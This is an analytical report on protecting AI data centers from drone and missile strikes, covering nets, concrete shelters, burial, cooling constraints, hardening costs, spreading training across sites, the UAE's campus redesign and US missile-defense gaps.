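Some drones will get past any air defense, so the damage also depends on what they hit. Hardening can keep a drone away from costly equipment, confine a fire to one room, or let a site keep working without the part it lost. The measures range from nets that workers can hang in weeks to rock caverns that take years to dig. Russia and Ukraine have tested the cheaper measures under attack, mostly at refineries and electrical substations.

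### Nets, frames and smoke screens

A net on a metal frame is meant to catch a drone, or set off its warhead, some distance from the equipment. Even a few meters help, because producing the same blast pressure at twice the distance takes eight times as much explosive. But warhead fragments fly through the mesh.

The net also has to be very strong. A Shahed-type drone weighs about 200 kilograms and flies at about 50 meters per second, so its kinetic energy is ½ × 200 × 50² = 250,000 joules. To stop it within 2 meters, the cables would need to exert an average force of 125,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a loaded truck. A jet-powered drone of the same weight flying three times as fast would have nine times the energy.

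Nets have a mixed record. In April 2024, metal cables stretched over a distillation column stopped a drone at Russia's Taneco refinery, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The same year, drones destroyed netted fuel tanks at a refinery in the Krasnodar region, according to a Ukrainian official cited in Charter 97's *Reservoirs Of Refinery Destroyed By Drones In Krasnodar Territory*. Netting also failed to stop a strike on a fuel depot in Velikiye Luki in February 2026.

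The oil company Rosneft cited the Velikiye Luki failure in a confidential presentation on protecting its sites. Hackers obtained the presentation, and Euromaidan Press' *Rosneft’s classified document recommended smoke screens against GPS-guided drones* (2026) describes its eight designs, including cable nets, scaffolding and walls of stacked shipping containers. Rosneft's engineers listed each design's flaws. The nets around storage tanks don't resist shrapnel, and the container walls would take thousands of containers per refinery. The presentation concludes that physical barriers "do not guarantee the safety of protected facilities".

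This is strong evidence, since the engineers were writing for their own company and had no reason to play down their designs. But some of the weakness came from Rosneft's decision to avoid permanent foundations, which would have required building permits and months of state review. Without them, a barrier might topple at the first hit. Refineries are also harder to protect this way than data centers, because a fragment that pierces a fuel tank can start a large fire, while one that pierces a cooling unit mostly causes a leak.

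Nets suit cooling equipment because they let air through, and they are quick to install. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports that Russian data center operators were already putting up nets by October 26, less than three weeks after the first strike on Yandex. Moscow had begun building frames for nets around electrical equipment in August, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. Nobody has published a price for netting a data center. The Carnegie Endowment cites an estimate that Russian companies of all kinds spent about 100 billion rubles, or more than $1 billion, on drone defense in 2024.

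Russia has also tried smoke screens. Rosneft recommended them but acknowledged in its presentation that drones steering by satellite coordinates don't need to see the target. Some newer Ukrainian drones also carry infrared cameras that can see through smoke. A smoke screen could also harm a data center cooled with outside air, because the fans might draw in smoke that clogs the filters or coats the circuit boards.

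### Barriers, spacing and spare equipment

Ukraine divides the protection of its power equipment into three levels. Level I is sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with stones). They stop fragments and debris from the side but do not protect against a drone diving from above. By 2025, Ukraine had installed them at 90 facilities in 21 regions, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025). Oleksandr Kubrakov, then the infrastructure minister, said that sandbags had "saved us many times" from the wreckage of drones and missiles (Babel's *Concrete blocks and sandbags*). Stone and sand are cheap, and crews can place them in days or weeks.

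Spacing equipment out reduces the chance that one explosion or fire will disable several units, as one probably did at the Moscow refinery, but it takes more land, pipe and cable. Spacing works best with spare capacity. If a hall needs 100 cooling units and the operator installs 120, in twelve separate groups of ten, the hall can lose any two groups and still run at full power. If it loses a third group, the operator can keep it running by slowing the chips by about 10%.

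Ordinary backup equipment offers less protection than this. Under Tier III, a common reliability standard, an operator can take any one component out of service for maintenance without shutting down the servers. It doesn't require the site to survive the loss of several components at once, which a single explosion can cause if they are close together.

Keeping spare equipment in a distant warehouse also helps. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research center, argues in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine's energy vulnerability* that reserve equipment is a better use of money than the heaviest shelters. Ukraine's grid operator, Ukrenergo, stocks replacement transformers for this reason. Cooling units and generators can also be stockpiled, but AI chips are poorly suited to it because they are scarce and lose value quickly.

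### Keeping a fire in one room

Fire walls limit how much a single hit can destroy. If they divide the $26 billion of hardware in a 1-gigawatt data center evenly among 20 rooms, a fire that destroys one room costs $1.3 billion. With 100 rooms, the loss is $260 million. The walls won't stop a drone, and they help only if doors close and builders seal the holes around pipes and cables.

Smoke can travel farther than flames, so each room needs its own air supply, with dampers that close and fans that stop when a detector senses smoke. ASHRAE, the American engineering society that sets cooling guidelines, describes liquid cooling as the dominant approach for AI hardware, so new AI halls should resist soot better than Yandex's air-cooled ones.

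Some data centers put out fires with gas, which spares the electronics from water, but a hole in the roof would let the gas escape before it could work. Separate power supplies for each room would also help. At Amazon's site in the UAE, firefighters had to cut the electricity to the whole building, whereas separate supplies would let them cut it to one room. Operators have to agree on that plan with the fire service before an attack. In a new building, these measures are mostly a matter of design and should add little to the cost or schedule. In a working data center, builders would have to close one hall at a time to install them.

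### Concrete around transformers

Level II of Ukraine's system is a reinforced concrete shelter around a large transformer, meant to withstand direct drone hits and missile fragments. By October 2025, Ukrenergo and a state construction agency had put 69 transformers into service inside such shelters. The best account of the program, *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025) from the news site Business Censor, draws on a parliamentary investigation.

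The investigation recorded only one case in which a missile broke through a finished shelter and destroyed the transformer. Several more transformers were lost where shelters were unfinished. The head of the construction agency said the shelters had withstood strikes at more than 14 substations. Some took up to 20 drone hits, according to Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal in Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. Officials who paid for the shelters have reason to praise them. The count of one failure is stronger evidence because it comes from investigators who accused the program of overpaying.

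Ukrenergo's shelters initially cost 69 million hryvnias (roughly $1.6 million) each, and later about 120 million (roughly $2.9 million). The construction agency reportedly paid 200–500 million hryvnias, and the investigators concluded that its prices were three to four times the market level. Shmyhal told RBC-Ukraine that a shelter costs less than one Patriot missile, and stopping a ballistic missile takes two or three Patriots. A shelter also remains useful after the first attack.

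Construction has been slow. Ukrenergo began building shelters in the second half of 2023 and had covered about half its transformers by late 2025. Design changes, air raids and corruption caused delays. The operator of a data center far from the front could build shelters faster.

Level III was supposed to withstand direct hits by individual missiles. The construction agency signed contracts for 22 such structures worth a total of 98 billion hryvnias, or about $106 million each. Foreign donors saw no point in paying for an untested design at every site, and most work stopped in 2024. As of October 2025, the agency had spent at least 16 billion hryvnias (about $380 million) on the structures without finishing any. Kharchenko says that protecting one substation this way costs three or four times as much as the equipment inside.

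Ukraine also could not cover whole power plants. The head of the construction agency estimated that a protective shell over one large thermal plant would take about five years to build and cost tens of billions of hryvnias. He proposed protecting selected parts so that the plant could keep running partially after a strike. A large AI campus is also too big to cover entirely, so protecting selected parts suits it too.

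### Reinforced roofs

Concrete over the computer halls would protect the most valuable equipment. Military aircraft shelters are the closest precedent, because they also protect expensive, fragile machines under a wide roof. *Concrete Sky*, a 2025 study by Walton and Shugart for the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, criticizes the US military for not building shelters of about $30 million each for B-21 bombers that cost more than $600 million each. A shelter would add about 5% to the price of each bomber. The study also cites researchers at RAND, who found that robust passive defenses were the most cost-effective way to make air bases more resilient.

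Combat experience partly supports this view. The US Air Force built 373 hardened shelters in Vietnam between 1968 and 1970 and found that they defeated mortar and rocket attacks, according to War on the Rocks. An earth-covered shelter also withstood a drone during Operation Spiderweb. However, in the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft destroyed many of Iraq's hardened shelters with guided bombs. A roof that stops drones with small warheads may fail against a heavy missile.

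The bomber comparison applies fairly well to computing. A 100-megawatt AI hall contains about $2.6 billion of servers and network equipment. If a B-21 shelter covers about 2,000 square meters, it costs $15,000 per square meter. At that price, covering a 20,000-square-meter hall would cost $300 million, or about 12% of the equipment's value. The cost could be lower, because a data center can have columns between the racks, which an aircraft shelter can't.

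Concrete protection is much harder to add to an existing hall than to build into a new one. Half a meter of concrete weighs about 1.2 tonnes per square meter, several times what most warehouse roofs can carry. An existing hall would need a separate structure built over it, and any rooftop cooling equipment would have to move. For a new hall, the structural work might add some months to a project that already takes a year or more.

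### Burial and caverns

By early 2026, the Ukrainian company Ukrenergo had completed one substation in an underground concrete bunker and was working on a second, at tens of millions of dollars each (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*). Ukrenergo has nearly 100 key substations, so burying them all would cost billions. *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026) puts the total for burying them all at only about $100 million, which can't be right because it would pay for just a few bunkers at that price.

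Companies have put data centers underground for decades, usually in spaces that already existed. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, calls them an expensive niche. The best documented is Pionen, a former civil defense bunker 30 meters beneath Stockholm. The internet provider Bahnhof opened it as a data center in 2008. Alger (2012), in *The Art of the Data Center*, interviewed the company about the project. Bahnhof blasted out another 4,000 cubic meters of rock, and the work took about two and a half years, twice as long as planned. The company called the center a commercial success but wasn't sure it would build another in rock. (It is now converting a second old bunker, in Gothenburg.)

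A company runs two data centers, known as the Swiss Fort Knox, in former military bunkers under the Swiss Alps (Fortune, 2017). Tencent, the Chinese internet company, dug tunnels into a hill in Guizhou province. The tunnels cover more than 30,000 of the site's 470,000 square meters and hold one-sixth of its 300,000 servers, according to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). Tencent uses them for its most important data.

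These sites use little power compared with a large AI campus. The table's figure for Iron Mountain's former limestone mine in Pennsylvania is an old one from SmartData Collective. The figures for Pionen and Tencent are rough estimates. Pionen's assumes 200 cabinets in its 500 square meters of server space, at the reported average of 5.7 kilowatts each. Tencent's assumes 50,000 servers at 500 watts each.

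| Site | Power underground | Share of a 1-gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|
| Pionen, Stockholm | About 1 megawatt | 0.1% |
| Iron Mountain, Pennsylvania | Up to 10 megawatts | 1% |
| Tencent tunnels, Guizhou | About 25 megawatts | 2.5% |

Heat is a bigger obstacle than space to putting AI data centers underground. At 100 kilowatts per rack, a 100-megawatt AI hall needs only about 1,000 racks, which would easily fit in Tencent's tunnels. But if Bahnhof filled its Pionen bunker with such racks, they would give off nearly 18 times as much heat as the current cabinets, and the bunker's ventilation shaft was designed to supply air for people.

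### Why a buried hall still needs the surface

A concrete box suits a transformer because an efficient transformer turns less than 1% of the power passing through it into heat. A data center turns more than 95% of its power into heat, according to Sullivan (2025), a Virginia legislator who wants the heat reused, and all that heat must reach outside air or water.

Burying a 100-megawatt hall cooled by air would require openings so large that they would undo much of the benefit of burial. The airflow needed is the heat divided by the product of the air's density, its heat capacity and its rise in temperature. If the air warms by 15°C, that is 100,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 15), or about 5,500 cubic meters per second. At 10 meters per second, the speed of a brisk wind, this flow would need an intake shaft about 23 meters on each side and an exhaust shaft of the same size.

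Water carries heat in far less space. If the water warms by 10°C, the same hall needs about 2.4 cubic meters per second, which can flow out through a pipe 1.2 meters wide and return through another. But the water then has to lose its heat somewhere. There are several options, and all have limits:

- **Dry coolers** blow outside air over pipes of warm water. At 1 to 2 megawatts each, the hall would need 50 to 100 of them, each about the size of a truck and all in the open air.
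- **Evaporative towers** are more compact, but they would use about 3,600 cubic meters of water a day and also have to stand outside.
- **A river, lake or sea** can absorb the heat through underwater pipes, which leaves less equipment on the surface. A full gigawatt would warm 24 cubic meters of water per second by 10°C, the flow of a small river.
- **District heating** can use some of the heat in winter. An underground data center in Helsinki heats thousands of homes (Area Development), but homes need little heating in summer.

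The rock around a buried data center can't absorb its heat for long. Bahnhof considered drilling into the mountain for cooling but dropped the idea because the heat would eventually have warmed the whole mountain. A 100-megawatt hall produces enough heat in a year to warm a cube of granite more than 400 meters on each side by 20°C.

Stored cold can cover short interruptions in cooling. Researchers Gnibga and Chien propose storing it in underground formations to reduce the load on hot days. A simple tank would need about 8,600 cubic meters of cold water to absorb the hall's heat for one hour. A full day would take enough water to fill more than 80 Olympic pools.

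Burial therefore protects the computers better than it protects their operation. If the cooling fails, the servers can switch themselves off within minutes, before they overheat. The owner of a 100-megawatt hall then loses about $2.3 million per idle day but keeps $2.6 billion of equipment. This is a good trade because cooling units are far easier to replace than AI chips. The operator still has to protect the surface equipment with nets, spacing and spares.

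Ventilation, drainage, fire suppression, humidity control and evacuation also become harder underground, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Vodafone Will Build a Tier III Underground Data Center in Ukraine*. Vodafone Ukraine announced the project in June 2026 but has not disclosed its size, cost or opening date.

### Russia's plans for camouflage and burial

Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations for protecting data centers in late October 2026. They divide critical sites into three classes, The Insider reported. Class K1 covers strategic facilities whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. K2 covers sites that support a region or an industry, and K3 covers corporate data centers whose failure would mainly hurt their owner. The recommendations call for building new K1 sites underground or in bunkers. They apply regardless of who owns the data center,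 according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). A private company's AI training site would probably fall into K3, even if its chips were very valuable.

For existing sites, the ministry recommends layered defenses and making the buildings less visible from the air. Camouflage might confuse a drone that uses a camera to find its target at the end of its flight. It does little against a drone flying to fixed coordinates, because large data centers are easy to locate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that their massive chillers are hard to hide. One regional governor proposed building data centers in open-pit coal mines with parks on top as camouflage, according to Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026). This might hide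 a small data center, but a large one would need rows of coolers above ground in the park.

The telecom company Rostelecom is discussing underground data centers with the mining company Nornickel, which knows how to dig and ventilate large spaces. Sources told the business daily Vedomosti that burial could protect against drones and certain missiles. But a Rostelecom source described burial as the last of three levels of protection, after backup copies at another site and computing spread over several sites, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). That order makes sense because backups are by far the cheapest of the three. The UAE is also considering some underground construction for its 5-gigawatt project, according to Warner's *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (2026).

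### What hardening would add to the price

Epoch AI's general figure of $38 million per megawatt closely matches its estimates for individual sites. *Google Omaha* (2026) lists $9.0 billion for 237 megawatts, and *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts. At that rate, a 100-megawatt hall costs about $3.8 billion, including $1.2 billion for everything except the computing hardware.

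The next table compares the cost of hardening with that $1.2 billion. The costs are rough estimates, and the first is little more than a guess. The second uses Ukrenergo's later price for four transformer shelters. The third assumes that cooling and power equipment makes up half of the $1.2 billion. The last is five times the cost of the reinforced roof, because Ukraine's Level III contracts cost about five times as much as its Level II contracts for the same number of substations.

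| Measure for a 100-megawatt hall | Cost | Share of $1.2 billion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets and stone-filled barriers | Under $10 million | Under 1% | Weeks to months |
| Concrete around four transformers | $12 million | 1% | Months to two years |
| A fifth more cooling and power equipment | $120 million | 10% | Months, if planned from the start |
| Reinforced roof | $300 million | 25% | A year or more |
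| Burial against missiles | $1.5 billion | 125% | Several years |

These sums look smaller when spread over the life of the building. A $300 million roof repaid over 20 years at 8% interest costs about $31 million a year, while a 100-megawatt AI data center costs about $850 million a year to own and run. The roof would add less than 4% to that annual cost, and burial would add about 18%. In Russia, industry representatives expected the ministry's measures to raise providers' prices by up to 10%. A concrete roof also outlasts the computers, so it can protect several generations of chips.

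The value of a roof, like that of point defense, depends on how often the owner expects an attack. Roofs for a 1-gigawatt campus would cost about $310 million a year. If each raid would otherwise cause a $1.3 billion fire, even roofs that stopped every drone would pay for themselves only if the campus expected a raid at least once every four years or so. Roofs are easier to justify where missiles could destroy much more than one room, or where the owner couldn't buy replacement chips at any price. Elsewhere, fire walls, spare cooling equipment and concrete around the transformers should come first.

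## Is it safer to spread the computing over many sites?

Dispersal doesn't make any building stronger, and how much it helps depends on whether the loss is data, running services or computing capacity.

### What dispersal protects

Data is the easiest part to protect. An AI developer's most valuable data is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can copy in under half an hour. To resume an interrupted training run, the developer also needs records of recent changes to the weights, which roughly triple the amount of data to copy. A distant copy is enough to protect all of this data, even if the computing stays in one place. But each copy also gives thieves another place to steal the model, so developers have to encrypt and guard the copies.

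A running service, such as a chatbot, can move to another site that has a copy of the model and idle chips. Spreading the computing over many sites therefore protects services only if the owner pays for spare capacity. Yandex had too little to cover the loss of several data centers at once.

Computing capacity is the hardest to protect, because a destroyed chip may take months to replace. Dispersal can only reduce the share that one attack destroys. AI computing is already quite dispersed worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing, an average of about 0.5% each. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), even the largest sites each held less than 2% at the end of 2025. A single strike therefore can't destroy much of the world's AI capacity, but it could destroy a large part of what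 one company or one small country has.

### Why training favors a single site

During training, thousands of chips each process a share of the same batch of data and calculate how the weights should change. They then combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. According to *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), developers normally train large models in one data center because of this constant exchange.

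Large models also need chips to share individual calculations, which takes even more communication. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes links of 800 gigabits per second between chips, in two-story buildings that keep the cables short. A signal in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so it crosses 200 meters in 1 microsecond and 1,000 kilometers in 5,000 microseconds.

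To train across distant sites, developers keep the most frequent exchanges inside each site. Each site trains on different data and sends the others only its combined changes to the weights.

### How well training across distant sites works

NVIDIA tested this with a model of 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips, split evenly between two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. Each data center combined its own results, then exchanged the totals with the other in small pieces while the chips kept computing. A signal took 21 milliseconds to go there and back, but training ran at more than 96% of its single-site speed.

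A much larger network looks feasible in theory. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Neighboring sites would need links of 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen training by at most 5%.

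Both designs synchronize the sites, which makes a training run easier to interrupt. If each of ten sites is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are working only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). A run that needs every site would stop ten times as often as a run on one site. Dispersal makes training safer only if the other sites can continue when one fails.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google method that spreads the computing over many sites. The method divides the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model. A central program collects the difference θ − θₘ between the shared weights θ and each group *m*'s weights θₘ, averages these differences and updates the shared model. The program handles one of 24 pieces of the model at each step and doesn't wait for groups that are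 late or missing. A group that returns after a failure copies the current model from a group that is still running.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds on average. With the chips split into eight groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for a standard method that can drop failed chips. Simulation also suggested that eight data centers would need links of 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. In a real test, Google trained a model of 12 billion weights across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with the standard method, though Douillard and colleagues call that comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would have arranged faster links.

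It is less clear how much the method reduces model quality. Google's models averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, compared with 64.4% with standard training. But Epoch AI calculated from an earlier study of DiLoCo that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. Google has improved the method since then, which may explain part of the difference. A considerable waste of computing can also make only a small difference to test scores.

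Google matched standard training only on models of up to 9 billion weights, far smaller than today's largest. Most of the failures it simulated affected scattered chips, whereas a strike could disable a whole site for months. The central program would need a standby copy at another site, because losing the program could stop the groups from sharing their training results.

Short breaks in the connection seem tolerable. In Reddy's simulations, missing 2% of the exchanges made the model's errors 0.8% larger, which was within the margin of error, and missing 10% made them 2.4% larger. The model was tiny, so these results are only weak evidence about large ones.

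Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from its scores, is easier to disperse. Most of the work is generating practice answers, and the chips that do this can be far from the chips that update the model's weights. *TensorHub* (2026) describes an experiment in which one data center did the training and another generated the answers. With ordinary software, each answering chip waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. With the TensorHub software, only the first two chips waited 2.5 seconds for the long-distance transfer, and they then passed the weights to the rest.

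Companies already link distant sites, mainly to get more power and space. Microsoft's campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 1,100 kilometers apart and operate as one system, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. However, Microsoft left out on-site generators and backup batteries for the AI chips in Atlanta because the local grid is reliable. That saves money in peacetime but leaves the chips without power if an attack disrupts the grid. Chinese researchers are also working on training across data centers, and Zhang (2025), in *GeoPipe*, reports an experiment on Huawei chips that cut idle time by up to 79%.

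Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus when they can get enough power for one, because many sites mean more permits, more local hiring and more complicated software. A future training method might also need more communication than long-distance links can carry.

### The UAE's redesign

The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles (26 square kilometers) of Abu Dhabi. Officials began reviewing the plan soon after Iran's first attacks, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September 2026. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to the report in The Straits Times.

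Officials were considering putting some data centers underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Three sources said the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the redesign was to being final, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

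G42, which leads the project, replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review". This is consistent with the sources, two of whom also expected the first phase to continue on the original site, with some added protection. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8 that two buildings with a combined capacity of 200 megawatts were complete. The developer is also due to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, another emirate, though that project may have nothing to do with the redesign.

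If the first phase reaches its planned 1 gigawatt, a fifth of the project's capacity will still be in one place. The other 4 gigawatts could be spread out without much harm to training, since the UAE is only about 500 kilometers across, half the distance in NVIDIA's test.

Data centers spread across the UAE would all still be within range of the same Iranian weapons. Those in the mountains might get less warning, because the mountains are in the north and northeast, nearest Iran. The sites could also share a power grid. At full size, the project could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). A national network would reduce the damage from one raid, but a long campaign could still disable much of it, as happened when Amazon lost one UAE zone after another. The UAE would need copies and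 spare capacity abroad to keep essential services running through such a campaign.

### One large site or ten small ones

The next table compares one 1-gigawatt AI data center with ten 100-megawatt ones. The figures are based on Epoch AI's cost estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt and the assumption that fire walls divide the halls into 50-megawatt rooms.

| | One 1-gigawatt site | Ten 100-megawatt sites |
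|---|---|---|
| Capacity idle if one site shuts down | 1,000 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
| Hardware lost if one room burns | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Hardware lost if an attack destroys a whole site | $26 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Point defense | 3 sets, $150 million a year | 10 sets, $500 million a year |
| Spare site to replace one that is lost | $38 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Network between sites | None | $110 million |
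| Extra building costs | None | $1.2 billion |
| Training speed lost | None | 4%, worth $340 million a year |

Dispersal saves the most on spare capacity. An owner with one large site would need a second just as large to replace it, while an owner with ten small sites would need only an eleventh to replace any one of them. Without a spare, losing one of the ten would leave 90% of the computing, and a 100-day training run would take about 111 days.

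The point-defense figures are based on the assumptions that one set costs $50 million a year and that the number of sets depends on the length of a site's perimeter. A site with ten times the area has a perimeter about 3.2 times as long (√10), so it needs about three sets. The network figure comes from applying Epoch AI's unit prices to 1,000 kilometers of buried fiber and ten sites. The extra building cost is based on a guess that small sites cost 10% more to build, excluding computing hardware. The figure for lost speed comes from NVIDIA's test.

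If the owner repays the network and building costs over 20 years at 8% interest, the ten sites cost about $820 million more per year, or roughly 10% of the cost of owning and running a gigawatt of AI computing. If dispersed training instead wasted a third of the computing, as Epoch AI's older estimate implies, that loss alone would be $2.8 billion a year. A company that only runs finished models for users would avoid this loss, because each small site can serve users independently.

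### Does having more sites mean more to guard?

Ten sites need more guards, fences and guns than one. Russia had this problem with its refineries, where covering every plant left each with too little protection. An owner with ten sets of point defense could put them all around a single site.

The figures in this table are for the earlier raid of 20 drones, with area defense stopping 86% and ordinary point defense stopping 70% of the rest. They rest on two assumptions: ten sets of point defense around one site would raise that 70% to 90%, and any hit shuts down the whole site. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure is for an attacker who sends all the drones to one small site, and the higher figure is for one who sends two to each.

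| Arrangement | Average hits | Average capacity shut down |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 3 sets of point defense | 0.84 | 580 megawatts |
| One site, 10 sets | 0.28 | 250 megawatts |
| Ten sites, 1 set each | 0.84 | 60–80 megawatts |
| Ten sites, no point defense | 2.8 | 95–260 megawatts |

For the same spending on point defense, the single site takes a third as many hits as the ten sites, but the ten sites keep much more of their computing running. Ten sites with no point defense lose about as much capacity as the heavily defended single site, or less, but they take ten times as many hits, and each hit could burn $1.3 billion of hardware.

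Whether one large campus or ten separate sites would lose less money depends on how long a damaged site stays closed. With ten sets of point defense in either case, the ten sites lose about $730 million more hardware per raid on average, but save about $4 million for each day a damaged site stays closed. They lose less overall only if the closure would last at least about six months. Amazon was still working on its UAE zones after that long. On a large campus, halls that can operate independently would shorten the shutdown.

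Ballistic missiles strengthen the case for dispersal, because most of them would probably get through. Five missiles could shut down an entire 1-gigawatt site, but at most five of the ten small ones. Dispersal also makes sense for a developer that can't tolerate any long interruption, whatever the hardware costs.

The risk of sabotage is a stronger reason to have fewer sites. A small data center needs a fence, guards and background checks on its staff just as a large one does, and a company with ten sites has to find ten reliable security teams. The fiber between sites also needs protection, ideally including a second route so that a single cut can't isolate a site.

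### Spare parts and moving the racks

Ten sites of the same design can share spare parts. Two or three spare transformers in separate warehouses would be enough, instead of one at each site, if attacks seldom damage more than that many at once.

Replacement chips are harder to find, but they don't have to match the old ones. Douillard and colleagues trained a model on two generations of Google's chips at once. The slowest groups of chips ran 18% behind the fastest, yet the model was as good as one trained with every group waiting for the others. An owner could therefore replace destroyed chips with older ones, or rent a different type, and add them to a run already under way.

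If the chips survive but the building doesn't, the owner can move the chips, as Yandex said it did with its supercomputers. Microsoft's newest racks use about 140 kilowatts each, so a 100-megawatt site would have roughly 700. A crew that could move 20 a day would need five weeks. The bigger problem is finding another building with enough power and liquid cooling for them.

An owner could build an empty reserve hall in advance. A 100-megawatt hall would cost about $1.2 billion, a third of the price of a complete spare site. It would help after damage to a building's power or cooling, but not after a fire that destroyed the chips. If no attack came, the owner could later fill the hall with new chips.

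## How exposed are data centers far from any war?

Most of the world's frontier AI computing is in the United States and China, thousands of kilometers from the fighting of 2026. The longest-range drones in those wars flew about 2,500 kilometers, so neither Iran nor Russia could have sent one from its own territory to Indiana. An attacker would have to bring a launcher closer, fire a missile that can cross an ocean, or use people already in the country. Vogt and Kollars argue in a Modern War Institute article that placing data centers inside the United States and China protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

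### Cruise missiles from submarines, ships and bombers

No American site is too far inland for a cruise missile. The point in North America farthest from the sea is about 1,650 kilometers inland, and even Iran has cruise missiles with a range of 2,000 kilometers. The hard part for an attacker is getting a submarine, ship or bomber near the coast.

Russian bombers repeatedly patrolled near Alaska in 2025, while Russia's newest cruise missile submarines made long deployments in the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (2026). Guillot heads US Northern Command, which defends American territory, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command. He told the Senate that China will be able to launch conventional cruise missiles at North America from submarines and aircraft "in the coming years". Russia can also fire from its own territory across the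 Arctic, which U.S. Northern Command's *Our Strategy* calls the dominant military threat in that region.

A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometers per hour takes about 75 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometers, but a ground radar near the target would detect it only in the last few minutes. The Mitchell Institute (2025), a research group linked to an association that supports the US Air Force, warns that such missiles can evade existing American radars and fly unpredictable routes. Glen VanHerck, who led Northern Command until 2024, spoke of "incredible gaps" in defenses against threats that fly below space, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former Northern Command leader warns of ‘incredible gaps’ in homeland defense*.

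These speakers all want more money for sensors, so they have a reason to stress the gaps. But Guillot is still asking for over-the-horizon radars, undersea listening equipment and airborne radar, which he would hardly need if the existing network tracked low-flying missiles well. The United States also has few weapons in place to shoot these missiles down. Fighter jets are ready to take off, but Washington is almost the only part of the mainland with permanent ground-based defenses against cruise missiles.

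### Ballistic missiles

Satellites detect the launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile almost at once, which gives the United States up to half an hour of warning. The main defense is interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. The military installed the 44th in November 2017, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. If commanders fired two at each warhead, 44 interceptors could engage 22 warheads. That might stop a small North Korean attack, but according to Guillot, China alone has more than 600 nuclear warheads, most of them on weapons that can reach the United States.

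China has begun to field a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, which Guillot says can reach Alaska. A nuclear power is unlikely to fire such a missile just to stop a data center, because the Americans could not be sure until it landed that the warhead was conventional.

### What Golden Dome is meant to protect

Golden Dome is the Trump administration's plan for a network of sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in space. The president's January 2025 order called for defense against every kind of missile attack from any adversary. On September 17, 2026, the program's head, General Michael Guetlein, described the narrower priorities of defending against a surprise attack on the country's leaders, which he called a "coercive decapitation" strike, and an attack by a rogue state. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026)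 calls this the first public account of how the Pentagon realistically plans to carry out the order.

The first stage, due by 2028, mostly connects existing defenses. The second, due by 2035, relies on new technology such as directed energy. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, but flight tests won't begin until 2027. Aerospace America (2026) reported that by August the program had one operational site and had held two tests, and that Guetlein would not say where the other sites were or how many there would be.

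The program may run out of money before it gets much further. It had committed about 90% of the $22.5 billion it had received, according to Aerospace America. The general warned in Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026) that the program would largely freeze unless Congress passed another special spending bill. The Senate majority leader indicated in September that such a bill was unlikely.

Estimates of Golden Dome's total cost range from Guetlein's $185 billion over ten years ($18.5 billion a year) to the Congressional Budget Office's $1.2 trillion over twenty ($60 billion a year). The budget office priced a system that would fulfill the whole executive order and had not been briefed on the Pentagon's actual design, so much of the gap is probably because the Pentagon plans a smaller shield. Senator Angus King drew that conclusion at a hearing on September 29. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*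 (Novelly, 2026) quotes him as saying that nationwide coverage seemed "not in the cards" and asking "who is protected and who isn't?"

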